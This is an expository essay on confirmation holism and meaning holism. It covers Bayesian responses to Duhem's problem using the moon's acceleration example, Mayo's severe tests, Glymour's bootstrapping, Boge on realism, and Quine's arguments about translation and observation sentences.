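The products add up to 20.06e, which is P(E) in Bayes' rule. T is true only in the combination that contributes 18e, so its new probability is 18e ÷ 20.06e, or about 0.897. A is true only in the one that contributes 0.06e, so its probability is now 0.06e ÷ 20.06e, or about 0.003. The failed prediction has barely lowered the probability of Newton's theory, but it has made the assumption about the tides very improbable.

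The value of e cancels out, so the blame would be divided between T and A in the same way even if the observations had been much less precise. Precision does affect how much a successful prediction supports T. Suppose that Laplace had been right, so that T and A together made the observed acceleration certain, and that the other figures were unchanged. The odds on T, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, would have risen from 9 to 1 to about 271 to 1. The failed prediction lowered them only to about 8.7 to 1. That is why scientists could reasonably celebrate Laplace's result and not be troubled much by Adams's.

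Newton's theory, T, survived mainly because nearly all of its serious rivals had just as much trouble accounting for the moon's acceleration. Dorling shows that it mattered much less that T started out more probable than A. If T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, while A falls to 0.067. But if every rival had predicted the acceleration with certainty, T would have fallen from 0.9 to about 0.15, and A only from 0.6 to about 0.51.

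Dorling thought this situation was common in the social sciences. On his reading, Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline in the long run under capitalism. Living standards rose instead, as almost any rival theory would have led us to expect. A follower of Marx could keep the theory by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis, such as one about how much power workers have within the system, but Dorling thought the theory would still be seriously damaged.

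### What the failure alone shows

In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), the philosopher Michael Strevens objects that Dorling's kind of solution begs the question against those who think that the problem has no solution. The observed acceleration affects our confidence in T and A in two ways. It shows that they are not both true, and Duhem's problem arises from this effect alone. It is also separate evidence that the tides matter, because it is 50 times as probable if they do as it is if they don't and Newton is wrong. Dorling's figures combine the two effects, so we cannot tell from them how much of the change in our confidence is due to the refutation itself.

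Strevens proposes to measure the refutation separately. We imagine learning only that T and A are not both true, without learning what the astronomers saw. When T and A are independent, Bayes' rule then gives

P(T | not both T and A) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) ÷ (1 − P(T) × P(A))

With Dorling's priors this is 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.783, and the corresponding figure for A is 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.130. The evidence still counts mostly against A, but it now noticeably lowers the probability of T too.

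The odds on T are multiplied by the probability that A is false, which is 0.4, so they fall from 9:1 to 3.6:1. The odds on A are multiplied by the probability that T is false, which is 0.1. On this measure, the hypothesis we were more confident of always loses less, and neither can gain. This is roughly how people reason when they trust a well-established theory more than a hasty assumption about the apparatus. Strevens argues that his measure also helps with the question of when scientists may rescue a theory by adding a hypothesis for that purpose. This seems plausible, because if A was doubtful to begin with, giving it up does little damage to the theory.

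The full evidence can raise the probability of a theory whose prediction has failed. Suppose that T and A are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. Together they rule out a result that has a probability of 0.9 if T is true and A is false, and 0.1 if T is false. Observing this result raises the probability of T to about 0.82. Learning only that T and A are not both true would have lowered it to about 0.33, but the result is also much more probable if T is true and A is false than if T is false. Dorling also discusses experiments that support a theory while seeming to refute it.

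Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied that Strevens's idealization is much stronger than it appears and oversimplifies the problem. In Dorling's case, for example, we get exactly Strevens's figures of 0.783 and 0.130 if we replace e with 50e in the table, which makes the acceleration equally probable in all three combinations that remain possible. Real observations are seldom equally probable under all the remaining possibilities. Strevens answered that they had misunderstood his aim, which was to isolate one part of the evidence's effect, not to calculate all of it.

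That seems a fair defence of the measure, but it limits what we can do with it. An astronomer in the 1850s who was deciding whether to give up Newton's theory needed to consider everything the observations showed, including how badly the rivals had done. Strevens's measure would have given the part of the change in confidence that was due to the failed prediction alone. Someone who wants to know whether Duhem's problem has any solution may find that part more interesting, because calculating it requires priors but not estimates of how well each remaining combination explains the result.

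### Severe tests

The American philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that Bayesians have redescribed Duhem's problem without solving it. According to Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, they set themselves the homework problem of finding probabilities that yield the verdict scientists actually reached. The same method can yield the opposite verdict. If scientists had held Dorling's degrees of belief with T and A exchanged throughout, the probability of Newton's theory would have dropped to 0.003 and that of the hypothesis about the tides would have stayed near 0.9. So the calculation cannot settle which distribution of blame is right until someone has justified the probabilities, and Mayo thinks that this is just Duhem's problem again.

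Reversing the blame on Dorling's approach requires exchanging more than the priors. With his own figures, A still takes the blame when T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9. We would also have to suppose that rivals to Newton's theory could easily explain the acceleration and that tidal friction could hardly do so. These suppositions are not entirely a matter of taste, since a physicist can work out whether a theory whose laws run equally well in both directions of time allows a steady acceleration. On Strevens's measure, exchanging the priors is enough to exchange the blame, because the measure depends only on the priors.

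Mayo has other doubts about Dorling's numbers. Giving T a probability of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all other theories together, including those nobody has thought of yet, and some Bayesians recommend leaving much more. Astronomers also already knew about the moon's acceleration when Adams found the mistake. If they were certain of it, P(E) was 1, and the evidence could not change their other beliefs. Dorling therefore has to ask how they would have bet before they knew. Mayo says she has no idea what odds a typical opponent of Newton would have accepted.

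Her alternative starts from how well scientists have tested a hypothesis, not how strongly they believe it. Roughly, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a result that agreed less well if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a thermometer always reads 37 degrees. Its reading agrees with the hypothesis that a patient has no fever, but the hypothesis has not passed a severe test, because the reading would be the same if the patient had a fever.

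On Mayo's account, an anomaly shows that T is wrong only if scientists have ruled out an error in A, which requires A to have passed a severe test. The evidence for A was lukewarm, so A had not passed one, and condemning T would have meant following a very unreliable procedure. But this does not show that A is false either, because that would take a severe test of the claim that tidal friction was causing the effect. Mayo thinks that the anomaly alone did not give scientists enough information to blame T, and that Dorling, with his figure of 0.003, wrongly treats this lack of information as strong evidence against A.

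This matches laboratory practice better than Dorling's reconstruction does. If a scientist blamed the tides by citing a personal degree of belief, other scientists would ask for evidence. Physicists can now also study the effect of the tides without relying on Laplace's or Adams's calculation, by comparing the earth's rotation with atomic clocks and measuring the distance to the moon with lasers.

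A holist will point out that every severe test relies on auxiliary hypotheses of its own, for example about the clocks and the lasers, and that these need testing too. But we do not have to test everything at once, because scientists can check the clocks in experiments that have nothing to do with the moon. Mayo's method does not refute the holist's logical point, but it shows how scientists can make progress anyway. It is less helpful than Bayesian estimates when nobody can find an independent test of an auxiliary hypothesis and someone has to decide what to believe in the meantime, which is when those estimates are most useful.

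### Testing one hypothesis by means of others

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the American philosopher Clark Glymour tried to show, without using degrees of belief, how evidence can bear on particular parts of a theory. In his method, which he called bootstrapping, scientists measure some quantities and use hypotheses from the theory to calculate others that they cannot measure directly. They then check whether all the values fit the hypothesis they want to test. The test counts only if the measurements could have contradicted that hypothesis.

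According to one law, the pressure of a fixed quantity of gas times its volume equals a constant times its temperature. We cannot read the constant off an instrument, but we can use the law to calculate it from other measurements. If gas in a sealed two-litre container has a pressure of 100 kilopascals at 300 kelvins, the constant is 100 × 2 ÷ 300, or two thirds. If we then heat the gas to 360 kelvins, the law implies a pressure of 120 kilopascals. A reading of 150 would count against the law, although we used the law to find the constant. The first measurement alone does not test the law, because whatever the reading, some value of the constant would fit it.

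This method explains why astronomers' observations of Mercury are not evidence about whether the moon is made of cheese. General relativity gives us no way to calculate what the moon is made of from the position of Mercury, so the observations could not have contradicted the claim that it is made of cheese. Glymour agreed with Duhem and Quine that we need some parts of a theory to test others, but he thought holists were wrong to infer that we can only assess theories as wholes.

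The result of a bootstrap test always depends on the hypotheses used in the calculation. If one of them is false, a good hypothesis may fail, or a bad one may pass because two errors cancel out. Glymour recommended testing each hypothesis in several ways that rely on different parts of the theory, because the same errors are unlikely to cancel every time. Even so, his method is better at assigning credit than blame, because a failed test does not show which of the hypotheses involved is at fault. Mayo reports that, according to the philosopher John Earman, Glymour's approach seems unable to explain why scientists sometimes blame the main hypothesis and sometimes an auxiliary one.

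### The least supported part

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, argues in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (2025) that if we cannot trace credit to the parts of a theory, the consequences for science are worse than most holists have noticed. His argument concerns scientific realism, the view that we have good reason to think successful scientific theories are at least approximately true.

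He begins with the fact that a hypothesis h cannot be more probable than a consequence c that it implies, because c is true whenever h is. So if the evidence does not raise the probability of c, it cannot raise the probability of h above c's initial probability.

Independent pieces of evidence can usually make us almost certain of a hypothesis. If a hypothesis starts at even odds, and each piece of evidence is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, five pieces bring the odds to 1,024 to 1. But suppose a hypothesis combines a claim about how electric currents and fields are related with a claim about what fields are, such as that they are states of an invisible medium. Suppose also that the two claims are independent and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, so the whole hypothesis starts at 0.15. Experiments may raise the probability of the first claim to 0.99, but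 if they leave the second at 0.3, the hypothesis reaches only about 0.297. No number of similar experiments can raise it above 0.3, because a theory with the same relations and no medium would predict all the results equally well.

Boge considers only the basic, relevant consequences of a hypothesis, using a definition from earlier work on the content of theories. If artificial consequences also counted, no evidence could support any hypothesis. For example, every hypothesis h implies "h is true or E did not happen". Observing E can never make that statement more probable, because it rules out the possibility that E did not happen.

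The rest of Boge's argument depends on a version of holism that applies within a single theory. According to Boge, evidence can support the parts of a general scientific hypothesis only by supporting the whole hypothesis. Maxwell's equations, for instance, involve claims about the nature of currents and fields and about the relations between them, and Boge argues that we cannot confirm either kind of claim without the other. The usual answer to Duhem, testing auxiliary hypotheses separately, does not solve this problem, because it would arise even if there were no auxiliary hypotheses.

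A realist might reply that evidence that makes a whole theory more probable also makes its parts more probable. Boge answers that evidence cannot make a part more probable if it supports a different hypothesis without that part at least as well. He thinks that scientists are typically in this position, which is a form of contrastive underdetermination. Later evidence may separate the rivals, but until then the probability of a hypothesis cannot rise above the prior probability of its least credible part. Boge concludes that much of scientific confirmation comes down to personal judgment, and that we lack good reason to believe what such hypotheses imply about reality. He does not doubt that science is useful or that its predictions are often reliable.

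Some realists, called selective realists, are more cautious. They believe only the parts of a theory that contribute to its success and that scientists keep when they replace it. Fresnel, for example, thought of light as a vibration in a medium, the ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects. A selective realist would therefore believe the equations but not that the ether exists.

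Boge replies that, if evidence supports the parts of a theory only through the whole, we cannot simply add up the evidence that each theory provided for the part they share. Selective realists must instead count the survival of the equations as evidence in its own right. But their survival is a fact about the history of theories, not an observation of light, and philosophers disagree about whether such "meta-empirical" facts can confirm anything. Boge thinks this controversy counts against selective realism.

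Boge's mathematics is sound, but a realist can resist the other premises. In the example about fields, experiments raise the probability of the relations but don't change the probability of the claim about the medium, so they do distinguish between the parts. To rule this out, Boge needs to show that a physicist cannot state the relations without also making a claim about what currents and fields are. This is plausible if "field" gets its meaning from the theory as a whole, but less plausible if we can describe fields by what they do to instruments, as Carnap described an electric current by the heat it produces and the silver it separates out. A realist can also point out that Boge's argument gives us no reason to doubt a particular part of a theory unless some rival hypothesis does without that part and explains the evidence at least as well. The mid-nineteenth-century rivals to Newton's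 theory, for example, explained the moon's motion no better than Newton's theory did.

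## From shared testing to shared meaning

Boge's doubts about scientific theories depend partly on whether physicists can say how fields and currents are related without also saying what fields are. That is a question about meaning, and Quine thought that holism about evidence helps a great deal in answering such questions. In *Epistemology Naturalized*, he added one premise to the thesis that we test sentences together, and concluded that most sentences have meaning only together with other sentences.

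### Peirce's premise and Duhem's

The extra premise comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that the meaning of a statement consists in the difference its truth would make to possible experience. Quine's argument is as follows:

1. What a sentence means depends entirely on what would count as evidence for its truth (Peirce).
2. A theoretical sentence has evidence only as part of a larger block of theory (Duhem).
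3. So a theoretical sentence has meaning only as part of such a block.

Quine counted almost every sentence as theoretical. The exceptions are observation sentences, such as "It's raining", on which competent speakers agree when they witness the same scene. "The fuse has blown" is theoretical in this sense, even though it is an everyday remark for an electrician.

The conclusion requires both premises. Someone who accepts only Duhem's premise can hold that sentences share their evidence but that each gets its meaning in some other way. Someone who accepts only Peirce's can hold, as the Vienna Circle did, that each sentence has its own evidence and therefore its own meaning.

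Quine asks whether we could still translate a single statement into observational language by writing a "chapter-length sentence". For "The fuse has blown", the chapter would describe everything anyone might observe if the statement were true, such as the lamp staying dark and the fan not turning. Even if there were infinitely many such observations, a finite chapter could imply them all, just as a few axioms can imply infinitely many theorems.

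Quine answers that length is not the problem. A blown fuse affects the lamp only if the lamp is on that circuit and has no battery, so "The lamp stays dark" belongs on the list only for someone who also believes these things. If we wrote these conditions into the chapter, as in "If the lamp is on that circuit, it stays dark", the chapter would no longer describe only observations, because "The lamp is on that circuit" is itself theoretical.

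Quine thought we could describe the observable difference that a large enough block of sentences makes, such as the sentence about the fuse together with many others about the wiring. He admitted that this description would be an odd sort of translation, since it would translate the block as a whole but none of the sentences in it. He preferred to call it the observational evidence for the theory.

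### Two translations of one theory

Quine then applied the argument to ordinary translation, for instance from English into Arunta, an Australian language, to support his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation. If the sentences of a theory have meaning only together, a translator can justify only the translation of the theory as a whole. Any way of pairing individual sentences is as correct as any other, provided the theory as a whole keeps the same observable consequences. Quine expected many different pairings to meet this condition, because a change in the translation of one sentence can make up for a change in the translation of another.

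Suppose a linguist studies a people whose physics resembles Newton's, and who think that a star can be at rest or in motion in space itself, regardless of how other things move. They use two sentences together to predict how fast the gap will grow between two stars, one beyond the other on the same line. The linguist has two translation manuals, which differ over one verb. Manual A translates it as "moves outward at", and manual B as "moves outward 3 km/s faster than".

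| Manual | Speed of the near star (first sentence) | Speed of the far star (second sentence) | Predicted growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 km/s | 5 km/s | 5 km each second |
| B | 3 km/s | 8 km/s | 5 km each second |
| A for the first, B for the second | 0 km/s | 8 km/s | 8 km each second |
| B for the first, A for the second | 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 2 km each second |

Each manual, used alone, gives the prediction that the speakers make. But under manual A the first sentence means that the near star is at rest, and under manual B it means that the star is moving. No other prediction will distinguish the manuals, because B adds the same 3 km/s to every outward speed the speakers mention, and in Newton's physics only differences between such speeds affect what anyone observes. The linguist must still use only one manual, because mixing them gives predictions that the speakers reject.

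Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, stresses that Quine is not just saying that meanings are hard to discover. He is saying that there is no fact about which manual is right. This is where he needs Peirce's premise. If meaning consists in evidence, and both manuals preserve all the evidence, there is nothing left for either to get wrong. Someone who agrees with Locke that words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind would reply that at most one manual matches the speakers' ideas. (Quine's well-known example of the foreign word "gavagai" mainly concerns a related question, what a single word refers to.)

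Any sensible linguist would choose manual A, because it is simpler. Quine agreed that linguists settle on one translation, but thought they do so by making many choices that are "arbitrary even though unconscious". Bostrom notes that Quine later allowed that a translator should look for a language simple enough for children to have learned, and for beliefs that suit the speakers' way of life. Bostrom thinks that everything relevant to what the speakers could plausibly believe and mean should count as evidence. In that case manual B may simply be wrong, because it is hard to believe that anyone learned the verb that way.

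The stars are also an unusually favourable case for Quine, because the manuals differ only over undetectable motion, as van Fraassen's two theories do. Quine's thesis covers ordinary theoretical sentences too. *Epistemology Naturalized* says we should expect complete rival manuals for a real language but gives no such pair. Bostrom found no good argument for or against the thesis, and guessed that the degree of indeterminacy is probably not very high.

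### Holism, atomism and molecularism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, meaning holists think that the meanings of words are so interconnected that a change in any one changes all the rest. Atomists think that each word has its meaning independently of the others. For example, "cat" might mean what it does because cats cause people to use it. Molecularists think that a word's meaning depends on a few other words. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, gives the example that "chase" might mean "try to catch".

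Quine's 1969 conclusion differs slightly from meaning holism as philosophers usually define it. He wrote that the single statements of a theory do not have empirical meanings, which suggests that only the theory has one. Most meaning holists say that each sentence does have a meaning, which it gets from its place among the others. A comparison from Block brings the two views closer together. On the holist's view, asking what a sentence means in isolation makes no more sense than asking what "of" means apart from the phrases that contain it, although "of" still makes a difference to those phrases.

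Confirmation holism does not entail meaning holism. An atomist can say that "litholite" got its meaning when mineralogists attached the name to a particular kind of crystal, and still agree that nobody can test a claim about litholite without relying on chemistry. In *Does epistemological holism lead to meaning-holism?*, Cozzo quotes the logician Dag Prawitz, who thought that identifying a theoretical sentence's meaning with its empirical consequences would be "a very crude meaning theory".

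Cozzo warns that rejecting Peirce's premise may not be enough to avoid meaning holism. Understanding a sentence plausibly involves knowing at least some of the ways in which people justify it or draw conclusions from it. The sentence's meaning would depend on everything we believe if each justification or inference did, but each depends on only some of our beliefs. Cozzo imagines a detective who finds a bloodstain and infers "Tom was in room 7" from a DNA test. If someone challenges the inference, the detective will have to defend some molecular biology, but not Fermat's Last Theorem. The detective might reach the same conclusion by tracing the path of a bullet, which involves no molecular biology.

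Some philosophers reach meaning holism by another route, which Fodor and Lepore reconstruct in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* as follows. Part of what a word means is its role in inference. To understand "dog", for example, we must be ready to infer "Rover is an animal" from "Rover is a dog". If Quine is right that there is no principled line between analytic and synthetic statements, there is also no principled line between inferences that belong to the word's meaning and inferences that merely reflect what we believe about dogs. So all of these inferences belong to its meaning.

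Block calls this argument fallacious. No principled number of hairs separates bald people from others, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. He adds that if only analytic inferences can be part of a word's meaning, and there are no analytic inferences, then holists have as serious a problem as molecularists. Fodor and Lepore share his doubt about the last step, though their main objection is that inferential roles cannot be meanings at all.

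### Whether Quine can keep Peirce's premise

Ávila Cañamares (2002) argues in *La cruzada de Fodor y Lepore contra el holismo de Quine* that Quine could consistently rely on a verification theory of meaning after attacking reductionism. In its general form, the theory is only the claim that meaning and evidence go together, which leaves open whether they belong to words, sentences or whole theories. The Vienna Circle assumed that they belong to sentences, and Quine rejected only that assumption.

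Quine is therefore consistent, but he also needs a reason to believe the premise. His reason is that a child learns its first words by hearing and using them in the presence of things that both child and teacher perceive, and that a linguist learning an unknown language has only this kind of evidence. People can differ internally in any way and still communicate, as long as they connect their sentences with the same shared circumstances. Quine concluded that the meaning we learn and translate is "necessarily empirical meaning and nothing more."

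This shows that our evidence about meaning is public, but it doesn't show that meaning consists of evidence. Almost everything we know about distant stars comes from their light, yet we don't conclude that stars consist of light. Quine could answer that stars help explain the light, whereas meanings that belong to single sentences explain nothing about how people speak. An atomist will disagree, since the fact that cats cause people to say "cat" seems to explain a good deal about how they speak.

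Atomism, however, has to account for mistakes. A fox at dusk may also cause someone to say "cat", and an atomist has to explain why this doesn't show that "cat" means "cat or fox at dusk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that atomists disagree on how to do this. Atomism is also hard to apply to words such as "unless", because there is nothing in the world to attach them to one at a time.

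### What a statement is

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Fodor and Lepore also argued that Quine's two premises do not fit together, because they require different ideas of what a statement is. Ávila Cañamares sets out their argument. Chemists before Lavoisier believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose someone hears about Lavoisier's experiments on burning and still says "Fire is the release of phlogiston". If a statement is only a string of words, Duhem's premise is trivial, since we can keep any string by changing what it means, as in the buttermilk example.

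If a statement is instead a string of words with a particular meaning, then by Peirce's premise its connections with evidence are part of what makes it that statement, so they could not have been different. But by Duhem's premise they could have been different, because they depend on which other beliefs we combine with the statement.

Ávila Cañamares answers that Fodor and Lepore apply Peirce's premise to single sentences, whereas Quine applies it to blocks of theory. The Taj Mahal is large, but it does not follow that each of its stones is. Similarly, a block can be tied to its evidence without each of its sentences being tied to evidence in the same way. If we change the auxiliary hypotheses, we have a different block with different evidence. Ávila Cañamares adds that Fodor and Lepore set out to criticize holism without assuming a rival theory of meaning, but assume one when they suppose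 that a sentence has its meaning apart from any theory.

This reply removes the contradiction, but if a sentence gets its meaning from the surrounding theory, people who keep "Fire is the release of phlogiston" by rewriting the rest of chemistry may have kept the words but not the meaning. Quine had in effect conceded this to Grünbaum, but the 1969 argument needs only the prediction thesis.

### Disagreeing and changing one's mind

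If everything we believe affects what our words mean, it is hard to explain how people can disagree. Block's example is "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon". Someone who accepts this sentence draws certain conclusions from it, and stops drawing them after rejecting it. If every inference counts towards meaning, the sentence now means something different, so the person has not changed their mind. For the same reason, two people who seem to disagree about Bernini are talking about different things. Fodor and Lepore add that on this view no two people ever share a belief, and nobody can translate anything.

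This objection is mainly a problem for philosophers who identify meaning with inferential role. For Quine, whether two people mean the same thing depends on which translations fit the evidence, and translating a neighbour's words as the same words in one's own speech works very well. Neighbours can therefore mean the same thing by "lead" even when their beliefs differ, and Quine can say that they disagree about Bernini. He cannot say that some further fact makes this a disagreement rather than a difference in how they use words. Block notes that it is controversial whether such a loose notion of meaning is useful to science.

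Other holists have proposed several solutions. The simplest is that two people's meanings can be similar without being identical. This seems right for "cat", since most of us believe much the same things about cats. It is less convincing for "Omaha", because someone who has never been there may share few beliefs about the city with someone who grew up there.

Similarity of meaning is also hard to define. If we call two people's meanings for "cat" similar because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, we assume that they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", which the holist denies. Fodor and Lepore think that the arguments against sameness of meaning work equally well against similarity. To answer them, a holist needs to measure similarity without counting shared beliefs, perhaps as a distance in some space.

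Another proposal divides meaning into a word's role in a person's thinking, which is holistic, and what the word refers to, which people can share. "Pork chops are generally better in Memphis than in Portland" is true in the same circumstances whoever says it, so two people can disagree about it even if they associate different things with Memphis. Similarity also becomes easier to define, because we can count beliefs as shared when they are true in the same circumstances. But Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two factors. If they are independent, a word could have the same role in our thinking as "water" but refer to the number four. A holist can answer that a word's role helps to determine its reference, but then differences between people's beliefs may affect reference too.

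David Lewis's proposal, which Block describes, does not require a perfect match. Suppose that three inferences, A, B and C, are closely connected with the word "if", and that anyone who accepts at least two of them means "if" by it. A person who accepts A and B and another who accepts B and C then mean the same thing by it, even if they disagree about A and C. The more generous the rule, the more likely another word will also satisfy it. Someone also has to decide which inferences belong on the list, although the list can be long and no single item is essential.

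Context can also help people share meanings. When someone offers us sugar for our coffee, it matters that we both believe sugar is sweet, but our beliefs about how farmers grow it don't matter. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami therefore ties a word's meaning in a conversation to the beliefs relevant there, which people are much more likely to share. This works least well when the speakers disagree about those beliefs.

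### Brown cows

Fodor and Lepore also raise an objection about how phrases get their meanings. We understand sentences we have never met, apparently because we know what their words mean and how the grammar combines them. Philosophers call this property compositionality. For example, anyone who understands "brown" and "cow" understands "brown cow". But suppose someone believes that brown cows are dangerous. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is then part of the inferential role of "brown cow" for that person, although it does not seem to follow from the roles of "brown" and "cow". If meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, inferential roles cannot be meanings.

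Fodor and Lepore argue that using degrees of belief doesn't help. Suppose two farmers each believe that there are 1,000 cows, ten of them brown, and 10,000 brown things altogether, and that nine cows and nine brown things are dangerous. For both, the probability that a cow is dangerous is 0.009, and the probability that a brown thing is dangerous is 0.0009. The first farmer thinks the dangerous cows are all brown, so for this farmer the probability that a brown cow is dangerous is 0.9. The second thinks the dangerous cows are all white and the dangerous brown things are all snakes, so for this farmer it is 0. The probabilities for "brown" and "cow" therefore don't determine the probability for "brown cow".

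A holist could say that only analytic inferences count towards meaning, such as the one from "brown cow" to "animal". But this brings back the distinction between analytic and synthetic, which Quine rejected. Fodor and Lepore conclude that nobody can accept all three of these claims: that phrases get their meanings from their words, that meaning is inferential role, and that there is no such distinction.

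Block replies that the role of "cow" can include the inference "dangerous if brown", so the role of "brown cow" does follow from the roles of its parts. To exclude such inferences, we would have to assume that only some inferences belong to the meaning of "cow", which a holist denies. McCullagh objects that Fodor and Lepore assume phrase meanings must come from single words alone. A weaker requirement is that they come from some finite stock of facts about the language, which could include the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous".

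Both replies keep meaning technically compositional, but they make it harder to explain how we understand new phrases. Someone who has never thought about purple cows understands "purple cow" at once, and does not seem to need a list of what follows if a cow is purple. Quine is in a better position because he did not identify the meaning of a word with its inferential role. As Bostrom's quotations show, he supposed that a linguist divides sentences into words and pairs these words with English expressions. Each translation manual therefore translates new sentences by combining translations of their parts, although which manual to use remains undetermined.

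### Learning a language in parts

The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that a holist cannot explain how anyone learns a language. On the holist's view, a child would have to know the whole language before fully understanding any sentence in it. Cozzo also quotes Dummett's complaint that holism "leaves it a mystery how we manage to communicate". We don't check whether people understand "hairdryer" before deciding whether they understand "There are two strawberries in the basket". Dummett preferred a molecular view, on which knowing a definite part of the language is enough to understand any given sentence.

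A holist can reply that understanding comes in degrees. Block points out that physics students learn "force" and "mass" together, while learning to solve problems, rather than one after the other from definitions. They presumably understand both only roughly at first. Connections between meanings can even make learning easier. Suppose a child has to match three words with three objects. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations if the words are independent, but only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 if the child assumes that no two words name the same object. On that assumption, a child who has learned two of the words knows the third without further evidence.

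This reply shows that some connections between meanings help learners, but it doesn't defend the claim that every change of meaning affects every word. If that claim were true, learning "hairdryer" would change what a child means by "strawberry", and each new word would partly undo what the child had already learned.

Dummett still has to say which part of the language is enough to understand a given sentence. Cozzo suggests looking at how people react to mistakes. Suppose Tom says he remembers being in room 7. Ethel accepts that he is sincere and that his memory is correct, but refuses to conclude that he was in room 7. We could not offer her further evidence, and would decide that she does not understand the sentence. But if she doubted the DNA test, we would explain some biology. According to Cozzo, a use belongs to a sentence's meaning only if we would treat rejecting it as a failure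 to understand the sentence. Understanding "room" may then require understanding "wall", because a room has walls around it, but it does not require understanding "hairdryer".

Quine could accept much of this. But the test relies on clear reactions, and in a case like Euclid's geometry, people might disagree about whether someone had misunderstood a word or proposed a new theory.

His own answer to Dummett starts from observation sentences. According to Ávila Cañamares, Quine's best arguments for meaning holism come from his account of how children learn, which Fodor and Lepore largely ignored. Children begin with sentences they can connect directly with what is happening around them. They reach theoretical sentences later, by "small leaps of analogy" that nobody could turn into definitions. So a child can understand "It's raining" before knowing any theory, but there may be no definite moment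 when it comes to understand "The fuse has blown".

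## How the web of belief touches experience

If the sentences of a theory got their evidence only from one another, the theory could be coherent and still have no connection to the world. Quine avoided this problem by giving a special role to observation sentences, such as "It's raining", which people can check just by being there. He kept revising his account of them for more than thirty years, partly because it is hard to say what two people share when they look at the same thing.

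### Sentences learned as wholes

Observation sentences are true on some occasions and false on others, unlike "Men are mortal". A speaker who witnesses the occasion accepts or rejects the sentence at once, without investigating further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "It's warm in here" with "There's milk in the refrigerator", which we answer from memory unless we are looking inside. Other competent speakers who are present must give the same verdict, so "My foot hurts" is not an observation sentence.

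In *Epistemology Naturalized*, Quine first considered requiring that the verdict on an observation sentence depend on no stored information "beyond what goes into understanding the sentence". But this assumes that we can separate understanding a sentence from knowing facts, which is the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths in another form. So he instead required that all members of a community give the same verdict in the same situation. Because they have had different experiences, a verdict they all share can't depend much on what only some of them know.

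A child's first sentences are observation sentences, often one word long, such as "Milk". Quine describes Martha teaching Tom to say "It's raining". She encourages him when she sees him noticing rain and discourages him otherwise, so she must be able to tell what he perceives. Tom learns the sentence as a whole, and its words are at first only syllables to him. Similarly, a child who says "Ball" whenever a ball turns up cannot yet ask whether it is yesterday's ball or another one just like it.

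Later the child meets the same words in other sentences. Someone who learned "Water" as a response to puddles and baths hears that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Because the word is the same, logic can connect what the chemist believes with what anyone can see in a glass. Quine thought that shared words were enough to link the observational sentences of science to its theoretical ones, without the special principles that philosophers such as Reichenbach had thought necessary.

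He was much less definite about how a child gets from one kind of sentence to the other. In one of his examples, the sight of Fido prompts the child to accept both "Fido" and "Dog". If the sound of the name comes to have some of the same effect as the sight of the animal, the child will accept "Fido is a dog" even when Fido is elsewhere. The child has in a sense confused the name with the dog, and Quine thought that such confusions help children learn a language. This is speculation, with no experiments behind it. That may be enough for Quine's purposes, since he mainly wanted to show that a creature whose only information comes through its senses could acquire a language like ours.

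### Where a theory can fail

A theory is supposed to hold at all times, so it cannot imply "It's cold", which is true only on some occasions. It can imply an observation categorical, which joins two observation sentences into a generalization. One of Quine's examples, which Verhaegh lists, is "When it snows, it's cold". This sentence is true or false once and for all, and anyone can test it. If we find snow on a warm day, we refute both the sentence and any set of beliefs that implied it, although we still have to decide which of those beliefs to give up. No number of cold snowfalls would prove it. The mineralogist's prediction about heated litholite is another observation categorical, at least for people who can recognize the crystal and the smell.

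Quine used this idea to define the empirical content of a set of sentences. Roughly, it is all the observation categoricals that the set implies, except those like "Robins are birds", where whatever prompts a speaker to say "robin" also prompts "bird". By this definition, most single sentences have no empirical content.

The definition is neater than actual science. When Europeans who believed that all swans are white first saw black ones, they had to decide whether to call them swans, and the generalization was refuted only because they did. "Salt dissolves in water" is true only if nothing unusual interferes, and nobody can list everything that might. In such cases, no definite set of beliefs strictly implies the prediction. Quine admitted that much of science may not fit his scheme for this reason, and said that he was describing only the central logical structure of testing.

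Some observation categoricals also show why we need to talk about objects. "When the sun comes up, the birds sing" requires only that there be birdsong nearby at sunrise. "When a willow grows at the water's edge, it leans over the water" requires more, because the willow that leans has to be the one at the water's edge. Quine makes the same point with a white cat that is facing a dog and bristling. The separate observation sentences "Cat", "White", "Facing a dog" and "Bristling" are all true of this scene, but they would also be true if a black cat were asleep while a white dog bristled at another dog. To exclude that second scene, we have to say that a single thing is a cat, white, facing a dog and bristling. On Quine's view, we assume that there are objects because they let us connect observations in this way.

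### From nerve endings to shared standards

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to accept it, together with those that would prompt the speaker to reject it. By a stimulation he meant the firing of a particular set of sensory receptors. He used receptors rather than external objects because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt a speaker to accept "Rabbit" just as a real one would. On his account, an observation sentence in one language correctly translates one in another if the two have the same stimulus meaning.

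But two people have no receptors in common, and their nerve endings probably do not correspond exactly enough for us to say that their stimulations are the same when corresponding receptors fire. Quine wrote in 1965 that it "surely ought not to matter" whether nerve endings correspond in this way. He had already compared speakers of a language to bushes that gardeners trim into identical elephants, with the twigs inside arranged differently in each.

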